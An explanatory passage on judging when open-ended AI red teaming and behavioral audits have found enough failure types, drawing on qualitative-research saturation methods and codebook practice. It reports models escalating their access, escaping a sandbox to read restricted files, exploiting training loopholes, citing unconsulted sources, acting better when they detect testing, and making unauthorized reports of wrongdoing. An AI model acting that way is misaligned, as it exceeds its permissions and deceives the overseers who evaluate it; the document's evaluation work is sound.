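# Knowing when open-ended red teaming has found enough failure types

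## What does open-ended red teaming produce, and why is its end hard to judge?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before they do damage. The practice began in military planning, where a "red" team played the enemy, and later spread to computer security. In AI, a red team of people, AI agents or both tries to provoke misbehavior in a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. A red teamer might try to talk the model into explaining how to make a weapon, or give it a tedious task and check whether it honestly reports the parts it skipped.

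In open-ended red teaming, a team searches for any way in which a model fails, without a fixed list of tests, and follows up whatever looks odd. Other red teaming is narrower, such as the work OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-5.5, which was aimed at the model's advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities. A behavioral audit is broad, like open-ended red teaming, and covers many scenarios, usually with one model probing and another scoring the results. These audits are cheaper to repeat than sessions with human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, lists expert red teaming by outsiders as a regular source of evidence. Anthropic held no expert sessions on chemical and biological risks for this model, because it did not advance the frontier, but still ran the automated behavioral audit.

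The usual alternative to open-ended red teaming is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, includes a suite of over 100 coding tasks, graded on six qualities such as honesty and caution about irreversible actions. The test ends when the model has attempted the last task, so testers know what share of it they have completed. An open-ended search can't have such a list, because its purpose is to find failures that no one has thought to list. Teams stop when the money runs out, the release date arrives or the findings start to repeat, and of these only the repetition is related to how much is left to find.

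### How an audit runs

The steps are easiest to follow in Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs now develops it with the red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's internal audit shares Petri's basic design but has many more scenarios. The company keeps most of them private so that they do not leak into training data and teach future models to recognize the test.

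An audit starts from seeds, which are short plain-English instructions describing a scenario to try. People write most of them. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), staff draft seeds using ideas from real incidents, other research and discussions with colleagues. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the resulting conversations and revise the seeds. Petri's first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic called too few to explore many edge cases. The January 2026 version had 181.

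An auditor model takes a seed and plays everyone except the target, which is the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, gives an example seed of one paragraph about flattery toward a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses that paragraph to invent the user, write the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and carry on a conversation of up to 30 turns. When the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. It can also invent tools for the target and make up their results. In Anthropic's internal version, the auditor can instead give the target real tools on an isolated computer, and a single session may contain dozens of separate conversations.

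Targets sometimes recognize a test and behave better because of it. Petri 2.0 therefore added an optional filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many seeds. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios put the temptation later in the conversation, among mundane material, and some targets missed it. Changing how a scenario is staged can therefore remove findings even if the target stays the same.

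When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception or sycophancy, and justifies each score in writing by citing particular messages. Petri has 38 built-in dimensions. People then use the scores to choose which transcripts to read, and can find things in them that the scores don't show. During the pilot run on 14 models, Anthropic noticed several targets trying to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked. Staff varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that the attempts depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were complicit. Some models even reported harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

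The internal audit has grown quickly. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenario descriptions and scored them on several dozen dimensions, 41 of which the card names. Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported about 4,100 sessions and about 2,100 descriptions. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) put the audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that September. Anthropic had meanwhile broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). People are still adding to the list of things to look for. The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, has a part on publishing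 harmful content to public package registries, the shared libraries from which programmers download code, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), while the card for 5.1 had no such heading.

The length of the scenario list and the number of runs per scenario determine when these audits end. The two cards that give full figures both average about two sessions per scenario. If a scenario produces a particular failure in one session out of 1,000, two sessions will miss it 998 times in 1,000.

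### From transcripts to failure types

An audit directly produces transcripts with scores. The scores work well for comparing models but poorly for describing a single model, because the judge scores every transcript on every dimension that could apply. For example, a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. The average score for a behavior therefore depends on how many scenarios could have brought it out, a number that Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". The average also doesn't show how many different things went wrong.

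To count failure types, a team needs a codebook, which is a written list of the types with definitions and rules for assigning findings to them. A finding is one recorded instance of a failure, from one session. A failure type is a category of findings that the team judges to be of the same kind. Suppose the target reports a real fraud to a regulator in one session and reports that candy contains sugar in another. A codebook might treat these as one type, "unauthorized reporting", or as two, because the target misread the facts only in the second. The number of types depends on such decisions.

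Failure types also differ widely in how often they occur. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had a model summarize them and had researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.2% of training episodes, the review flagged the model for escalating its own access to the computer it was working on. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut the task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. Other behaviors, such as citing sources the model had not consulted and retrying a failed action hundreds of times, turned up in at least a few instances. According to automated monitoring of internal use, unauthorized data transfers occurred in less than 0.0002% of the model's responses.

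Because some failure types are so much more common than others, any search will turn up the common ones within the first few dozen findings and then find new types more slowly, whether five or five hundred rare types remain.

### An invented log

In an invented example, two teams, A and B, search for failures in the same customer-service agent, a model that can look up accounts, issue refunds and send mail. They pool their findings in one log and use one codebook to sort them into failure types, such as "claims to have issued a refund that it did not issue" and "gives one customer's address to another". After 120 findings, counted in blocks of 20, the log is as follows.

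| Findings | New types in this block | Types found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 11 | 11 |
| 21–40 | 5 | 16 |
| 41–60 | 3 | 19 |
| 61–80 | 2 | 21 |
| 81–100 | 2 | 23 |
| 101–120 | 1 | 24 |

The discovery curve plots the right-hand column against effort, measured here as the number of findings. The log leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so readers cannot tell from it how much work each block took.

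Of the 24 types, the teams saw nine exactly once (singletons) and four exactly twice (doubletons). The other 11 types account for the remaining 103 findings. Team A found 18 types and team B found 15. Both teams found nine of the types, only team A found another nine, and only team B found the other six.

The curve alone would lead a manager to stop testing, but other counts in the log suggest that some types may still be missing. The first 20 findings brought 11 new types and the last 20 brought one. Qualitative researchers face the same decision when they interview people. They call the point at which further data add nothing new saturation, and this log seems close to it. However, if any one of nine sessions had gone differently, the log would hold 23 types instead of 24, and nothing in it would show that one was missing. Fewer than half of the types turned up for both teams, although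 both were testing the same agent.

Any of several processes could have flattened the curve and produced the same six numbers. The agent may have few failure types left to find. The teams may have kept trying the approaches that worked before. The people sorting the findings may have become more willing to file an odd case under an existing heading as the codebook filled up.

The strength of the searcher also affects what red teaming finds. Anthropic ran its audit of Mythos Preview twice, once with an older model as auditor and once with Mythos Preview itself. Mythos Preview drew out surprising and concerning behavior more effectively, and in more realistic scenarios. The specific findings changed with the auditor, but the ranking of models by score followed the same trends.

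In a related case, Anthropic staff tested new environments for training models to operate a computer, checking for loopholes before using them, but Mythos 5.1 still exploited loopholes during training. A full audit then flagged around half of the environments for rewarding such exploits or making them possible. Anthropic says the earlier testing missed these problems because it used older, less capable models and because no one retested the older environments after the testing improved.

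### Three meanings of "enough"

When the manager asks whether the teams have found enough, the question can refer to three different quantities.

One quantity is the number of unseen types, which equals richness (the total number of failure types the search could find) minus the 24 in the log. It matters to a team that wants a complete catalog, for instance to write a training example against each type.

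Another is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next finding, drawn in the same way, belongs to a type not yet seen. A team deciding whether to pay for another week of searching will care most about this, since it measures how soon more of the same work would find a new type.

The last quantity is the harm that the unseen types could do once people are using the model. It depends on how often each type occurs in use and how much harm one occurrence does. Anyone deciding whether to release the model needs to know this quantity, but a list of findings sorted by type doesn't include it.

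The three can disagree completely, as an example with three agents shows. Because the example is invented, we know all the agents' failures. A search of each agent has just ended, and some failure types remain unseen.

| Agent | Unseen types | Occurrences of each per 10,000 failures | Chance that the next finding is new | Cost of one occurrence | Cost of unseen types per 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
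| Travel booking | 40 | 1 | 0.4% | $10 | $400 |
| Translation | 1 | 500 | 5% | $2 | $1,000 |
| Medical records | 2 | 1 | 0.02% | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The booking agent has the most unseen failure types. They are so rare that about 15 of the 40 would remain unseen after another 10,000 findings, but they do so little harm that this hardly matters. The translation agent has only one unseen type but the highest missing mass, so a short further search would probably find it. Another 60 findings would have about a 95% chance of revealing that type.

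Red teaming of the medical records agent looks nearly finished by both measures. There is a 99.6% chance that the team's next 20 findings would all be of familiar types. A team that relied on the discovery curve would stop testing this agent first, even though its two missing types do a hundred times as much harm as the translation agent's one.

The cost column assumes that failures occur in use in the same proportions as in the search, an assumption that real audits deliberately violate. Anthropic does not draw its scenarios from the distribution of real use, because it wants to concentrate on the most telling or dangerous situations. Because missing mass is measured on the search and harm occurs in use, a failure type that an audit rarely finds may be common among customers, and one that it often finds may be rare among them.

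Real tests do turn up rare failures with serious potential. While an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1, the model broke a restriction in one of thousands of trials. It submitted code to a compiler that ran outside its sandbox (the sealed-off computer meant to contain it) and so retrieved files that it should not have been able to read. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but noted that the same route could in theory have been used to run arbitrary code. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation, but no one had logged it as a finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar oversight in the company's own records. In the summer of 2026, a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins into real systems identified three incidents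 but missed a set of transcripts that held a fourth.

Rarity and harm may also go together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes as a limitation that some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". If so, a team cannot assume that the failures it has not found are as mild as the singletons in its log. For the customer-service agent, the singletons, the doubletons and the overlap between the teams give some indication of how many types are missing and how soon the next would appear. The teams would have to judge how harmful the missing types could be from other evidence, such as what the agent has permission to do.

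## What does saturation mean in qualitative research, and does it justify stopping?

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced saturation in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), a book about building theories from interviews and observations. In their method, a researcher analyzes each batch of data before deciding whom to approach next. The analysis produces categories with properties, such as the conditions under which a category's cases occur. A category is saturated when further data no longer help the researcher develop its properties. Under the original definition, which Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) quote in *Saturation in qualitative research*, the researcher must also seek out groups that "stretch diversity of data as far as possible" before judging a category saturated.

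This would be a demanding standard for the customer-service agent in the invented log. One category would be "claims to have issued a refund that it did not issue." The teams would try large and small refunds, angry and polite customers, and a payment tool that sometimes returns an error, choosing each case to differ from earlier ones. The category would be saturated once such cases stopped changing the teams' account of when the agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, regardless of how many other failure types there were.

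Later writers used the term more loosely. Saunders and colleagues trace a shift from developing the categories a researcher already has to checking whether new codes or themes still appear. A code is a label that an analyst attaches to a passage, and a theme is usually a broader pattern, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. Some writers separate saturation from analysis and let interviewers stop when they keep hearing the same comments. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, distinguished having a complete list of issues from understanding each one.

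| Kind of saturation | What no longer appears | What it would mean for the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | New properties of a category in the theory | Contrasting cases no longer change the explanation of why the agent invents refunds |
| Data | New information of any kind, often judged before formal analysis | Testers feel that they keep seeing the same conversations |
| Code | New codes, or changes to the codebook | No new failure types appear and the definitions hold |
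| Meaning | New dimensions or nuances of a code | Further address leaks happen only in ways already described |

Researchers often claim saturation without explaining which kind they mean. Hennink and colleagues cite a review of 18 articles in one journal that mentioned data saturation. Fifteen claimed to have reached it but did not make clear how. Saunders and colleagues give examples of researchers who declared saturation and then kept interviewing to make sure. In one, a study of women with breast cancer in Bahrain, the researchers found no new themes after the tenth interview but held two more to confirm saturation. Saunders and colleagues attribute this hesitation to the claim being a prediction about data that no one has collected. Researchers can test it only by collecting more data, which means reversing the decision to stop.

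### How many interviews saturation took

Funders and ethics committees usually want a sample size before a study starts, so researchers have tried to measure when saturation typically occurs. The best-known attempt, *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006), analyzed 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. Interviewers asked everyone the same main questions in the same order and followed up on key answers. Two analysts built a codebook, updated it after every six interviews, and recorded each new code and changed definition.

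The first six interviews produced 80 of the 109 codes that the analysts eventually applied to the Ghanaian data. The next six added 20, which brought the total to 100, or 92%, and the remaining 18 added nine. The 30 Nigerian interviews then added five codes, one of which was new in substance. Guest, Bunce and Johnson concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview. They called it data saturation, but they measured the stability of a codebook, which the table lists as code saturation.

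Twelve interviews contained 97% of the codes that ended up in the most frequent third, but 82% of those in the least frequent third. The analysts measured a code's importance by the share of interviews in which it appeared. That is reasonable for describing what a group of people has in common, but in red teaming a failure that appears once may be the most harmful one in the log.

Hennink and colleagues studied 25 interviews with patients of an HIV clinic for US military veterans, to learn why some stay in treatment and others drop out. They reached code saturation after nine interviews. According to a summary by Sim, Saunders and colleagues in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, the first interview supplied 53% of the codes and the first six supplied 91%. Hennink and colleagues measured meaning saturation by finding the last interview that added a new dimension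 to a code. Codes for concrete matters usually reached this point by the ninth interview. Codes for more abstract things, such as perceptions and feelings, could take 16 to 24 interviews, and some never reached it. Since the study had only 25 interviews, a larger one might have found a number higher than 24.

The gap between the two results matters to a team that has to fix the failures it finds. A few sessions may be enough to add "gives one customer's address to another" to the codebook, but working out which requests trigger the leak could take many more.

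Both studies compared the codes found at each stage with the total at the end, so the final interview always brings the share to 100%. In the invented log, the teams had found 19 types after 60 findings. If they had stopped at 80 findings, with 21 types, they could have used the same method to report that 60 findings were enough to reveal 90% of the types. But those 19 types are only 79% of the 24 known after 120 findings, and more searching could lower that share again.

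*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* reanalyzes five studies with 30 to 70 online interviews each. In every study, 15 to 23 interviews were enough to find 90% of the codes, but the last new code came within three interviews of the end, even in the study with 70 interviews.

### A rule with three settings

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a rule that has a fixed denominator and that a team can apply while still collecting data. The researcher chooses a base size, a run length and a new-information threshold. The base size is the number of initial interviews whose themes are the basis for comparison, and the run length is the number of consecutive later interviews checked for new themes. After each interview, the researcher divides the number of new themes in the latest run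 by the number of themes in the base. A result at or below the threshold, which is either 5% or zero, counts as saturation.

Their example uses a base of four interviews, which contain 37 themes, and then counts the new themes in each run of two interviews. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven themes, or 19% of the base. Interviews 6 and 7 add four, or 11%. Interviews 7 and 8 add one, or 3%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the researcher stops and reports saturation at interview 6, plus two interviews to confirm it. In the same invented data, interviews 13 to 20 contain four more themes, but no later run of two adds more than 5% of the base.

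To test the rule, Guest, Namey and Chen used three real studies with 40, 48 and 60 interviews. From each study they drew 10,000 random samples of interviews, in random order, and applied the rule with bases of four to six interviews and runs of two or three. With the 5% threshold, the median stopping point fell between six and 12 interviews, not counting the confirming run. By then, the median share of the study's codes found was between 62% and 83%, depending on the study and the settings. With the zero threshold, it was between 69% and 90%. A researcher who stops at 5% can expect to miss between a sixth and more than a third of the codes the full study would have found. The real shortfall may be larger, because the full studies may have missed codes too. The sampling method also allowed the same interview to appear twice in one sample, and because a repeated interview can't add new codes,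 the test would tend to reach saturation a little early.

The base for the customer-service log is its first four blocks, which contain 80 findings and 21 types. With a 5% threshold, the result depends on the run length.

| Run length | Findings in the run | New types | Share of the 21 base types | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 81–100 | 2 | 9.5% | No |
| One block | 101–120 | 1 | 4.8% | Yes |
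| Two blocks | 81–120 | 3 | 14% | No |

A manager can choose a run of one block to support stopping or a run of two to support continuing. Guest, Namey and Chen did not test a run of one, and they recommend longer runs for a more cautious answer.

Other choices change the result just as easily. The base size made almost no difference in the three interview studies, but it matters in the log. A base of three blocks has 19 types, so one new type is 5.3% of the base and the last block no longer passes. The people sorting the findings could also have split that block's one new type into two, which would have raised the share to 9.5% and made the log fail with either run length. If they had filed it under an existing heading, the share would have been zero. With a base this small, the result depends on how someone classified one or two findings.

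Guest, Namey and Chen argue that their ratio cancels out such differences, because an analyst who codes more finely will have more themes in both the base and the run. This holds only if finer coding increases both numbers in the same proportion, but fine distinctions often create rare codes, which tend to turn up late. *Exploring the parameters of “it depends”*, from FHI 360, the research organization where Namey and Chen worked, advises that saturation comes sooner when there are fewer codes. In the reanalysis of five studies, the study with the largest codebook (657 codes) needed 60% of its interviews to find 90% of its codes, while the others needed 33% to 44%. That study also had the fewest interviews, so codebook size may not be the whole explanation.

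A stopping rule designed for interviews can also end a red team's search far too early, because one interview can yield many codes, while each finding in the log belongs to exactly one type. Six interviews in Ghana yielded 80 codes, more than 13 per interview. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, describes an older rule by Francis and colleagues, under which researchers might analyze ten interviews and stop once three more in a row add nothing. If the teams had treated the first 20 findings as their initial sample and then waited for three repeats in a row, they would have stopped by finding 40. Findings 21 to 40 include 15 repeats and five new types, which split the repeats into at most six runs, so at least one run has three or more. The teams would have found at most 16 of the 24 types.

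Researchers also use these rules to defend samples they have already collected. Guest, Namey and Chen allow their rule to be applied retrospectively, and *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged-care homes, applied it that way. Used like this, the rule describes how novelty declined but plays no part in the decision to stop.

### Are themes found or made?

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, object to the concept of saturation itself. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, they distinguish work that relies on a codebook from what they call reflexive analysis. In codebook work, a team settles its codes early and applies them to the rest of the data. In reflexive analysis, codes never become final, because the analyst renames, splits, merges and abandons them as her understanding deepens. She then builds themes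 from the codes, and each theme is an interpretation shaped by what she knows and wants to find out.

If analysts make themes in this way, there is no fixed number of themes to find. Another reading of the same interviews could always produce one more, so finding no new themes only means that the analyst stopped interpreting. Braun and Clarke's earlier commentary, *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, contrasts the view that themes are like diamonds scattered in the sand, waiting to be picked up, with their own view that a theme is more like a cake, which doesn't exist until someone bakes it from the ingredients. They consider saturation incoherent for reflexive work, and would have researchers decide when to stop by judging whether the data are rich enough for the question.

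Another of their criticisms applies even if themes exist in the data before anyone analyzes it. Some researchers turn their interview questions into themes. Every participant answers the questions, so every theme appears almost immediately and saturation is nearly inevitable. Broad, superficial codes have a similar effect. The same could happen in a behavioral audit. If a team used Petri's 38 built-in scoring dimensions as its failure types, it could never find more than 38, so its discovery curve would flatten however many other ways the model failed.

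Guest, Bunce and Johnson had already answered part of this objection in 2006. They agreed that anyone can find endless ways to divide up even a small set of interviews, but argued that the practical question is how few interviews are enough for particular analysts with a particular method and aim. They accepted that they could return to their data and add to the 114 codes, but thought this unlikely if the analysts, techniques and objectives stayed the same. Their answer defends a narrower claim about saturation. A team may say that its own way of working has stopped producing new codes, but not that another team would find none.

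Braun and Clarke accept that researchers may be justified in judging that there is "no new" information when they ask structured questions about concrete matters, the participants are alike and the codes are broad. So the two sides hardly disagree about codebook work, which includes counting failure types. Their dispute over whether themes exist before analysis doesn't by itself rule out saturation in red teaming, but Braun and Clarke's other conditions are harder for a red team to meet.

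### Choosing a sample size in advance

*Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses* (Fugard and Potts, 2015) proposes calculating the sample size instead of waiting for saturation. The researcher decides how common a theme must be to matter, how many instances of it she wants, and how sure she wants to be of getting them. If a share *p* of people would express a theme, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen people expresses it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Sim and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs 19 interviews to be 95% sure of hearing a theme at least once if 15% of people would express it. If only 10% would, she needs 29. Fugard and Potts also calculate that 29 interviews give an 80% chance of hearing a 10% theme at least twice.

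The formula drew several published replies. Braun and Clarke objected that it treats themes as objects already present in the data, and that a single instance is not evidence of a theme. Sim and colleagues added the statistical objection that the formula requires a random sample, while qualitative researchers usually choose participants for a reason. It also assumes that participants' accounts are independent of one another, and it requires the researcher to know how common a theme is before discovering it. Fugard and Potts had presented the formula as a practical aid to planning and did not want it to become a ritual requirement. Braun and Clarke concede that it may have some value where teams code with a fixed codebook.

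Some of these objections are weaker in red teaming. A team doesn't need to know how common an undiscovered failure type is, because it can choose the lowest frequency it cares about. If the log's 120 findings were independent random draws, they would have at least a 95% chance of including any particular type that accounts for 2.5% or more of failures. For a type that accounts for 1%, the chance would be 70%, and the teams would need 299 findings to raise it to 95%. If the agent had ten such types, the teams should expect to have missed three, but the formula doesn't estimate how many such types the agent has.

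The objection about independence is more serious for a red team than for most interviewers. A tester who sees one strange refund will try variations on it, so findings arrive in clusters, and 120 of them may carry only as much information as a much smaller random sample. Sim and colleagues describe a simulation by van Rijnsoever of a population with 101 codes, in which an average code had less than a 10% chance of appearing in any one interview. Researchers who chose people at random needed more than 1,000 interviews to see every code. If they could always choose someone who would add at least one new code, they needed 46, and if they could choose whoever would add the most, they needed 20. No red team knows in advance which session will reveal something new, but the simulation suggests that following a good hunch can still be very useful. However, a team that follows its hunches can't use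 the formula for random samples to show that it has looked long enough.

Braun and Clarke prefer a different planning aid, called information power. Malterud, Siersma and Guassora proposed it on the principle that a study needs fewer participants when each one provides more relevant information. As Sim and colleagues summarize it, five things reduce the number needed:

- a narrow aim
- participants whose characteristics closely fit that aim
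- well-developed background theory
- rich dialogue in the interviews
- an in-depth analysis of a few people rather than an exploratory comparison of many

By this reasoning, a team that only wants to know whether the customer-service agent leaks addresses needs relatively few sessions, particularly if the agent has realistic account records and the testers are skilled at probing it. A team looking for any kind of failure needs many, because its aim is as broad as possible and it has little theory about where to look.

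Information power is useful for planning a search and for explaining why one budget is larger than another, but it gives no number and no result that could show a team it had stopped too soon. Sim and colleagues also doubt that the five factors work separately or have the same effect in every kind of study. A red team would most need the recommendation by Malterud and colleagues to reconsider the sample as a study proceeds, but Sim and colleagues say this idea is not developed.

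### What carries over to red teaming

Failures are more clearly independent of the analyst than themes are. If the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way and the payment records show none, it has failed, whatever anyone calls the failure. One instance proves that the agent can fail this way, whereas Braun and Clarke would not accept one instance as a theme. Some failures leave more room for interpretation, and two testers can disagree about whether the same reply is flattery. But false refund claims and leaked addresses are either there or not, and a search for them can in principle find them all.

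Failure types depend on the analyst, because the analyst's codebook defines what counts as one type. Two teams could each apply their own codebook consistently to the same 120 findings and get different discovery curves. Fixing the definitions in a codebook gives the count of 24 types a clear meaning, and any claim of saturation then applies to the types as that codebook defines them.

The open-ended search is a larger obstacle. Guest, Bunce and Johnson warned that their results do not apply to unstructured, highly exploratory interviews, because new questions bring new answers and saturation becomes "a moving target". FHI 360 describes the conditions under which a study may never reach saturation: a complex topic, a very mixed sample, the aim of finding wide variation, unstructured questions and fine-grained codes. Most open-ended red teaming meets at least four of these conditions.

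If a team holds its scenarios, auditor and codebook fixed until new types stop appearing, it has good evidence that this setup is nearly exhausted and that more of the same would be a poor use of money. It knows much less about what other setups would find. In the invented log, team A's curve could have gone flat at 18 types while team B was finding six that A never saw.

Glaser and Strauss's original version deals with this problem better than the later ones, because it requires the researcher to look for contrasting cases before stopping. Anthropic's staff did something similar when they changed one factor at a time in the scenario about reporting wrongdoing. A red team would treat a flat curve as the signal to bring in a different auditor, other tools or another language. If the curve stays flat through several such changes, the case for stopping gets stronger, though no one has measured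 how many changes are enough.

Even then, the rules in this literature track only when new types appear and ignore how often the old ones have recurred. Suppose the teams had seen each of the 24 types five times. The six rows of the log could be the same as they are now, and the last block would still come out at 4.8%. But the teams would have much better grounds for stopping than they do now, when they have seen nine of the types only once.

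## When are two failures the same type, and do coders agree?

The invented log's count of 24 types depends on how someone sorted the findings. Before a team can draw conclusions from the count, it has to decide what makes two failures the same type and check that a second person would sort the findings the same way.

### From findings to a codebook

Codebooks usually begin with open coding. A coder reads findings without any list of categories and describes each in a few words, such as "says refund is on its way, payment tool had returned an error". After a few dozen findings, she groups similar descriptions and drafts a codebook. Each entry needs a definition, rules, and examples of both findings that belong and similar ones that don't. The team then tries the draft on more findings, merging entries that coders can't tell apart and splitting entries that contain clearly different failures.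 When the changes stop, the team freezes the codebook and sorts every finding again.

In *TACT*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure of this kind in which AI models do most of the coding. They tried it on 256 threads about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Three models from different companies read all the threads independently, with the same prompt, and proposed 130, 58 and 110 codes. Another model merged overlapping codes and two researchers edited the result, which produced a codebook of 80 codes. The three models then coded every thread, but they applied 34 of the 80 codes too inconsistently to meet the researchers' standard. The researchers consolidated those codes, which left 72 in the codebook, and had the models code every thread again.

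One model proposed more than twice as many codes as another from the same threads. Human researchers had sorted these threads into 48 categories in 2023, and the TACT codebook, with 72 codes, had a counterpart for 46 of them. The two schemes covered largely the same problems, but the models divided them more finely. For example, they used separate codes for company networks that block Copilot and for Copilot overriding the editor's keyboard shortcuts. Neither 48 nor 72 is the true number of things programmers wrote about, because the count depends on how finely they are divided.

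Recoding early findings can change the discovery curve. Suppose the one new type in the log's last block (findings 101 to 120) appeared because the team split "claims to have issued a refund that it did not issue" into cases where the payment tool returned an error and cases where the agent never called the tool. The first 20 findings may already have included both kinds. If so, recoding them moves the new type to the first block, which then has 12 new types, and leaves none in the last block. The search then looks closer to finished, although the findings are the same.

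By default, TACT drops any code that fewer than three respondents support, although researchers can restore it. That is reasonable for interview research into what programmers commonly want. In the red-team log, a minimum of three findings would delete all nine types found once and all four found twice, leaving 11. A red team has to keep these rare types, because a rare failure can be a serious one and because estimates of unseen types depend on how many types were found once or twice.

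The other habit is closing the codebook permanently. TACT's coders can't add codes once the researchers have approved the list, which stops the categories from drifting, but they can mark a passage as not covered. In an open-ended search, the team is looking for those uncovered cases. The team can freeze the existing definitions, keep the uncovered findings in a separate pile, and add new types from the pile at set times, recoding the whole log each time.

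### Four ways to group failures

Even a careful team needs a rule for grouping failures. It can group them by the agent's visible behavior, by cause, by the resulting harm, or by the fix that would prevent them. The table groups eight invented findings about the customer-service agent by behavior and by cause.

| Finding | Type by behavior | Type by cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Says a refund is on its way after the payment tool returned an error | False refund claim | Ignores a tool error |
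| 2. Says a refund is on its way without having called the payment tool | False refund claim | Skips the tool |
| 3. Says it has changed a delivery address after the account tool returned an error | False claim of an address change | Ignores a tool error |
| 4. Says it has mailed a receipt after the mail tool returned an error | False claim of a sent receipt | Ignores a tool error |
| 5. Gives out the wrong customer's address after a search returned two people with the same name | Address leak | Confuses two accounts |
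| 6. Refunds the wrong customer after a search returned two people with the same name | Refund to the wrong person | Confuses two accounts |
| 7. Gives a customer's address to a caller who says he is her husband | Address leak | Accepts an unproven identity |
| 8. Issues a refund above its limit to a caller who says she is a manager | Refund above the limit | Accepts an unproven identity |

Grouping the same eight findings by behavior gives six types, four of them singletons, while grouping them by cause gives four types, one of them a singleton. A team that grouped by behavior would therefore seem to have much more left to find than a team that grouped by cause.

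Grouping by harm gives three types. Findings 1 to 4 leave a customer without something the agent promised, 5 and 7 expose an address, and 6 and 8 cost the company money. Finding 6 also leaves the rightful customer unpaid, so a coder could group it with the first four. Grouping by fix also gives three types, but with different members. An automatic check of the agent's claims against the tools' records would catch findings 1 to 4, asking for an order number would prevent 5 and 6, and proper identity checks would prevent 7 and 8.

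How to group failures depends on what the team will do with the types. An engineer who has to repair the agent benefits most from grouping by cause or fix, while a manager deciding on a release needs failures grouped by harm. Behavior is easier to count because coders can usually read it from the transcript, which may not show the cause. To establish that the tool error led to finding 1, someone would have to rerun the conversation with a working tool. Grouping by fix is even less stable, since one well-designed round of training might prevent all eight failures and so make them a single type.

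Even experts have trouble sorting failures by mixed principles. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, each meant to illustrate one of 12 ways AI systems fail. They asked eight specialists in responsible AI to review the scenarios. After the review, the researchers moved two scenarios to another category and noted other plausible categories for four more. In one of those four, the chatbot drafts a letter contesting a parking ticket and cites precedents that don't exist. The scenario's category was lack of transparency about the model's limits, but it also fitted hallucination, where a model invents facts.

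The 12 categories include visible behavior such as hallucination, causes such as poor training data, and human actions such as malicious use. One incident can easily involve two of these. Li and colleagues also wrote their scenarios to fit the categories, which should make them easier to sort than findings from a real search. A team can avoid some of this difficulty by defining its types by one principle and recording the others as separate labels. Finding 6 would then count once, as a refund to the wrong person, with notes on its suspected cause and its cost.

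### Measuring agreement

To test a codebook, two people sort the same findings without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the share of findings on which they agree, but this makes the coding of rare types look better than it is. If two coders check 100 findings for a rare type such as "gives one customer's address to another", they will agree on most of them because both answer no, even if they disagree about which findings belong to the type.

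| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 3 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 90 |

They agree on 94% of the findings. But each of them answered no 93 times, and two people who answer no that often will agree most of the time even if they never read the findings. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned the same number of yeses and noes at random. Both coders would then say yes to the same finding with probability 0.07 × 0.07, and no with probability 0.93 × 0.93, so pₑ is 0.87. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the type had been common, with 47 shared yeses and 47 shared noes, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

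Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

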